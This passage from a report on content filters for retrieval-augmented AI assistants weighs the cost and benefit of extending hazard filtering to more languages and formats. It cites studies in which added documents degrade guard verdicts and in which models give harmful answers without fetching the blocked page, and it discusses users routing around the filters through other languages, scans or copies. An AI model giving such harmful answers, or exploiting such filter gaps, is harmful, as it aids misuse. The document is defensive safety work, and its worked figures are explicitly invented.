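The guard caught 97.1% of the harmful pairs when it read only the request and 86.1% when it read the request and page together, so adding the page made it worse. With a neutral request, the joint check flagged 42.2% of the enabling pages, compared with 53.7% when the guard read only the page. (The 53.7% is higher than the 39.4% in the first test, so the result also depends on the set-up.) The joint check flagged none of the 488 harmless pairs, which supports a false positive rate below about 0.6%, but the pages in those pairs were trivia, so they are weak evidence of how the guard would treat virology.

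Documents can also cause a guard to misjudge a harmful request. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, adding five passages from Wikipedia to harmful prompts changed 10.9% of verdicts on average across five guards, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict on 24% of the prompts. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten for most of the guards. Giving the guard more time to reason, or instructions about the added context, helped only slightly.

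On this evidence, a joint check is not worth more than another language. Separate checks on the request and the page would have caught at least 97.1% of the harmful pairs and 45.6% of the neutral ones, more than the joint check in both cases. Better recall on English pages could be worth a great deal, depending on what withholding a page prevents.

### How much harm a withheld page prevents

The best evidence comes from Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They used a language model to write harmful questions whose answers appear in English Wikipedia articles, and put 346 of them to five open models. Each model answered with no documents, with a set that included the article containing the answer, and with related articles that did not contain it. The table shows how often the models gave the correct harmful answer:

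| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% |

The last column approximates what would happen if a perfect filter removed the page with the answer and left the other search results. The rate of correct harmful answers was 28 to 72 percentage points lower than in the middle column. This supports filtering retrieved pages, although the study did not test a filter. Only 32 of the questions concerned chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and everything in the test was already on Wikipedia.

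Withholding a page does not always prevent a harmful answer. In the last column, Qwen still gave harmful replies more often than with no documents, which fits the earlier finding that related pages can prompt a model to use what it already knows. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, measured how often seven open models answered a harmful request without fetching the page they had been given. These answers added 11.2 percentage points to the average rate of harmful responses. Most of that came from one model, Mistral 7B, which rarely fetched the page and gave a harmful answer without it in 59.5% of all cases. A better retrieval filter would do little to reduce harmful answers from a model like that.

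### A formula for benefit and cost

The benefit of closing a gap is the number of hazardous retrievals it prevents:

prevented retrievals = hazardous retrievals × added recall × share missed by other safeguards × share not diverted

- **Hazardous retrievals** are the times the system fetches a hazardous page in that language or format. An operator can estimate the number by auditing a sample of pages.
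- **Added recall** is the new filter's recall minus whatever recall the old one already had there. For scans and other files that need parsing, the operator should measure it on the original files.
- **The share missed by other safeguards** excludes retrievals after which a prompt check, the model's own refusal or a reply check would have prevented harm anyway.
- **The share not diverted** excludes retrievals after which the user gets equivalent material through another gap.

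The AgentReveal results give a starting point for the third input. The guard caught 97.1% of openly harmful requests and none of the neutral ones. If half of all hazardous retrievals follow a neutral request, a prompt check with the same catch rates would miss about 51% of them. The main model's own refusals would not lower that share much, because the seven models in *Before Retrieval Begins* fetched the page for 95% to 100% of neutral requests to summarise it, compared with 8% to 90% of harmful requests about the same page.

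None of the studies cited here measured diversion. Someone who wants the hazardous content on a blocked page will probably look for a replacement, but a researcher who came across the page by accident will not. An agent may also find another copy just by continuing its search.

The cost of closing the gap is:

cost = computing + false positives × cost of each false positive

An operator can compare languages and formats by the cost per prevented retrieval. That cost should include fixed costs such as labelling, spread over the expected number of queries.

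### A worked ranking

Every number in this example is invented. An operator handles a million queries and is deciding which of four gaps to close first: a common language, a rare language, scanned pages or data tables.

| Gap | Hazardous retrievals | Added recall | Missed by other safeguards | Not diverted | Prevented retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common language | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
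| Rare language | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Scanned pages | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Data tables | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Each false positive costs $5, the earlier figure for a specialist's review:

| Gap | False positives | Computing | Total cost | Cost per prevented retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common language | 2,000 | $500 | $10,500 | $3,500 |
| Scanned pages | 800 | $3,000 | $7,000 | $5,600 |
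| Rare language | 300 | $60 | $1,560 | $39,000 |
| Data tables | 1,500 | $100 | $7,600 | about $42,000 |

The common language comes first even though covering it costs the most in total. The rare language is by far the cheapest to cover, but it comes third because covering it would prevent only one hazardous retrieval in 25 million queries.

False positives make up at least 95% of the cost for the two languages and the data tables, so a more precise filter would save much more there than cheaper computing. Scanned pages are the exception. If one of the cheaper designs in the previous section cut their computing cost from $3,000 to $300, scanned pages would cost $3,440 per prevented retrieval and narrowly rank first.

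Using a single price for all false positives also favours languages with few sources, because it understates the cost of filtering them. If a wrongly blocked page in the rare language costs its reader $15 because there is no substitute, the cost per prevented retrieval in that language rises from $39,000 to $114,000.

**Better English recall** can be assessed with the same calculation. If the shares for other safeguards and diversion stay the same, improving English recall prevents more retrievals than covering the common language when hazardous English retrievals per million queries × added recall is greater than 12. With 60 hazardous English retrievals per million queries, recall would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points. Raising it from 50% to 80% would prevent 4.5 retrievals per million queries, compared with 3 for the common language.

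A weak English filter also reduces the value of every other extension. In the first section's example, where three pages carry the same hazardous content, at least one page gets past a filter with 80% recall about 49% of the time. At 50% recall, this rises to about 88%, so a user blocked in another language has little trouble finding the material in English. An operator whose English recall is closer to 50% than to 80% should usually improve it before adding languages.

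### When to close gaps together

The ranking is sensitive to diversion. If nearly everyone blocked in the common language moves to scanned pages, the share not diverted might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Covering the common language would then prevent only 0.6 retrievals, at a cost of $17,500 each, and scanned pages would come first.

But diversion can also go the other way, from scanned pages to the common language. Closing both gaps at once removes both escape routes. Suppose the share not diverted is 0.1 for either gap alone and 0.5 for both together:

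| What the operator covers | Cost | Prevented retrievals | Cost per prevented retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common language only | $10,500 | 0.6 | $17,500 |
| Scanned pages only | $7,000 | 0.25 | $28,000 |
| Both | $17,500 | 4.25 | about $4,100 |

An operator willing to pay $10,000 per prevented retrieval would reject both extensions if it judged them separately, but together they cost less than $5,000 per prevented retrieval. Operators should therefore compare groups of gaps as well as single ones. Good groups include formats that often contain the same document, such as a web article and its PDF, and two scripts of one language. Scanned pages in the common language belong to both gaps, so the operator should count them only once. Covering them requires both a parser and a guard that work in that language.

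No operator can close every gap, and machine translation lets users search in languages they cannot read, so someone determined to find hazardous material may succeed whichever gap the operator closes next. Closing gaps can still slow the search. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which sets out how a developer could argue that its safeguards are adequate, suggests measuring how much time users would have to spend looking for gaps and whether that effort would deter them. On this view, the share not diverted includes people who could find another route but give up first.

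### How severity changes the order

So far, every prevented retrieval has counted equally. A page that explains in general terms why a toxin is dangerous should count for much less than a complete protocol. The simplest correction is to multiply the benefit by a severity weight, with 1 for an average hazardous page.

If a typical hazardous data table contains exact data that would otherwise take an expert months to produce, the operator might give it a weight of 10. The cost per weighted retrieval then drops from $42,000 to about $4,200, which moves data tables from last place to second, ahead of scanned pages. The tests with hazards concealed in attached data suggested that routine subject filters may be poor at finding such hazards, so the operator should check that the added recall of 0.3 applies to the most serious tables.

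The weight should reflect the difference the assistant makes. The safety case estimates the risk with the assistant and its safeguards, then subtracts the risk if the assistant did not exist. It suggests measuring risk in expected deaths per year or financial damage. By this method, a hazardous English page that anyone can find and follow would get a lower weight than a badly scanned page in a language the user cannot read.

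The same reasoning helps an operator decide whether any of these extensions is worthwhile. Most people who open a hazardous page don't intend to misuse it. If one in 10,000 prevented retrievals would have contributed to a serious attack, then at $3,500 per prevented retrieval, the operator spends $35 million for each contribution it prevents. That might be worth paying to prevent a pandemic but not a minor poisoning. The one in 10,000 figure is another guess, but stating it lets others challenge it.

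### What to do when the inputs are guesses

An operator will rarely know all four inputs, and errors in them multiply. If each could be twice as high or half as high as estimated, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction. It is unlikely that all four errors point the same way. If they are independent, a factor of about 4 is more typical:

| Gap | Estimate | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
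| Common language | $3,500 | $900 to $14,000 |
| Scanned pages | $5,600 | $1,400 to $22,000 |
| Rare language | $39,000 | $10,000 to $156,000 |
| Data tables | $42,000 | $11,000 to $169,000 |

The order within each pair means very little. The difference between the top two and the bottom two is more reliable, though their ranges also overlap.

The next step is to check which input would change the decision. The common language ranks above scanned pages as long as its share not diverted is above about 0.31, so a better estimate of diversion would help settle that choice. The rare language would match the common one only if hazardous pages in the rare language were about 11 times as frequent as assumed.

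An audit can test the second possibility. If the 300 false positives reflect a rate of 0.5%, the system fetches about 60,000 pages in the rare language per million queries. Eleven hazardous pages among them would be about 1 in 5,500. If the operator audited roughly 16,000 pages and found no hazardous ones, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was lower than that, provided the audit missed none. At 6,000 tokens per page and $10 per million tokens, running them all through a strong general model would cost about $1,000. The model's recall in the language may also be poor, so the operator should first test it on known hazardous documents.

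The definition of a hazard also adds uncertainty. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three automated judges label the same replies. For questions about chemical weapons, one judge labeled 15.8% of replies unsafe and another labeled 33.0% unsafe. For cyberattacks, the first labeled 24.0% unsafe and the second 4.2%. If an operator used a different judge for each gap, the ranking could reflect differences between the judges rather than the gaps.

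### Blocking broadly first or waiting for evidence

Some operators will have to decide before they have good estimates. They can block broadly and narrow the filter later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology checks, or extend coverage only where they have evidence of a benefit.

The main argument for blocking broadly is that wrongly withholding a page usually does limited damage, and users can complain if they see a notice, whereas a missed hazard may go undetected until someone has used it to do irreversible harm. Blocking broadly also closes several gaps at once, so blocked users have fewer unfiltered languages and formats to turn to, and the operator can use every flag to train a more precise filter.

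The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives some support for this. It endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, but also says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. It considers it an advance when targeted methods reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, and accepts that these methods take more effort than cruder ones.

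The main weakness of blocking broadly is that the operator may never narrow the filter, especially in small languages. If one in 100 false positives leads to a complaint, the common language in the example produces 20 complaints per million queries and the rare language produces 3. The operator therefore needs almost seven times as long to collect the evidence to correct the filter in the rare language, and fewer customers are asking for the correction. If the filter drops pages silently, customers may not complain at all.

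Waiting for evidence avoids this problem and spares researchers false positives from filters with no demonstrated benefit. It also keeps operators from adding languages just to advertise a larger number. But the evidence may never arrive. With one hazardous retrieval per million queries and an added recall of 0.4, a filter would catch one hazard in the rare language every 2.5 million queries. An operator who waits for several real catches would leave the language uncovered for years, and anyone who discovered the gap could use it in the meantime.

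A reasonable compromise is to block broadly only for a short, specific list of the most dangerous material, in every language and format that the filter can read. False positives should be relatively rare on such a narrow list. For everything else, the operator should actively collect evidence and wait for it before blocking broadly. A broad block also needs to expire on a set date unless someone can show that it is still justified. Otherwise, users of small languages have to rely on the operator remembering to lift it.

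### What regulators require

We found no regulatory minimum in the rules we examined for the languages or file formats that a retrieval filter must cover. The closest provisions concern testing and disclosure.

The EU code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. It requires developers to evaluate models in the "modalities" relevant to a risk, such as text or images, and to test safeguards more broadly and deeply the more their case for safety depends on them. A developer that relies on a filter to keep a model safe would therefore find it hard to justify testing the filter only on English prose. However, the provisions on evaluation and safeguards do not specify a recall, a false positive rate or a list of languages. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models.

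The EU's Digital Services Act goes further on languages. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 42 DSA*, very large online platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated content moderation is in each official language of the member states. They must also report how many people they assign to moderation in each language and those people's linguistic expertise. Because these rules only require publication, a platform can comply while reporting poor accuracy. The rules cover Portuguese but not languages without official status in a member state, such as Hindi and Arabic.

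The requirement to report accuracy by language may not apply to AI assistants. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the obligations that come with that designation. The reporting requirement mentions platforms but not search engines, so on its wording it would not apply to ChatGPT. Even if it did, a filter that withholds retrieved pages from a model might not count as content moderation.

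Developers may have their own coverage criteria. An organisation that buys a filter can ask the vendor for recall and false positive rates by language and format, and make them a condition of the contract. A list of "supported languages" is not a substitute for these rates, because it gives no measure of how well the filter works in any of them.

### Running a trial

A trial can replace many of the guesses before the filter withholds anything. For one language, the procedure is:

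1. **Set limits.** Write down the lowest acceptable recall, the highest acceptable false positive rate in each field and the most the operator will pay per prevented retrieval. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise begins its five-step process for evaluating safeguards by having developers state what the safeguards must achieve. Limits that the operator chooses after seeing the results are too easy to adjust to fit them.
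2. **Log without acting.** Run the filter on live traffic and record what it would have withheld, but let every page through. The log should contain the page, language, format and score, but not the user's identity, since it is effectively a record of what researchers read.
3. **Review the flags.** Specialists who read the language label a sample from each field, following the earlier procedure for borderline documents. Small fields need a larger share of their flags reviewed, or the largest field will determine the result.
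4. **Measure recall separately.** Live traffic contains too few hazards for this, so the operator needs a secure set of known hazardous documents in the language. The earlier section on non-English text gives sample sizes.
5. **Decide.** Extend the filter, adjust it and repeat the trial, or withdraw it.

Suppose the operator in the worked example logs 100,000 pages in the common language, with a limit of 0.5% false positives in every field. The results, again invented, are:

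| Field | Harmless pages | False positives | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and microbiology | 10,000 | 180 | 1.8% |
| Pharmacology and toxicology | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| All other subjects | 80,000 | 230 | 0.29% |
| Total | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

The overall rate just meets the limit, but two of the three fields do not, so reviewers who did not separate the fields would have approved the extension. Having two specialists read all 500 flags would cost $5,000.

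It might seem sensible to extend the filter only to the subjects that passed. But most hazardous biology is likely to be in the two groups that failed, so this would incur much of the cost for little of the benefit. The operator should adjust the filter instead, for example by retraining it on harmless virology papers in that language, and repeat the trial on new pages. Limits for the three possible decisions might look like this:

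| Measure | Extend | Adjust and repeat | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on known hazardous documents | At least 60% | 40% to 60% | Below 40% |
| False positive rate | Below 0.5% in every field | Above 0.5% in some fields | Still above 0.5% after two adjustments |
| Cost per prevented retrieval | Below $10,000 | $10,000 to $30,000 | Above $30,000 |

If the measures support different decisions, the decision should be based on the worst result. A filter that catches almost nothing is useless even if its false positive rate is low, and high recall does not help a virologist when the filter wrongly blocks one in 50 of the pages she needs.

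Logging without blocking cannot measure whether a filter diverts users to other languages and formats, because users have no reason to switch until something is blocked. The operator should therefore begin the extension with a notice and a route of appeal, and keep logging in the languages and formats that remain uncovered. If hazardous retrievals there rise after the extension, users may be moving to those gaps. Such a rise takes time to detect because hazardous retrievals are rare. Even if the log caught every one, detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per million queries would take more than two million queries before the extension and as many after it.

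The limits should still apply after the extension. An update to the guard or the parser can change the error rates in one language without affecting English, so the operator should repeat the review after each update and at least once a year. If a field exceeds its limit, the filter should return to logging-only mode in that language until the operator fixes the problem.
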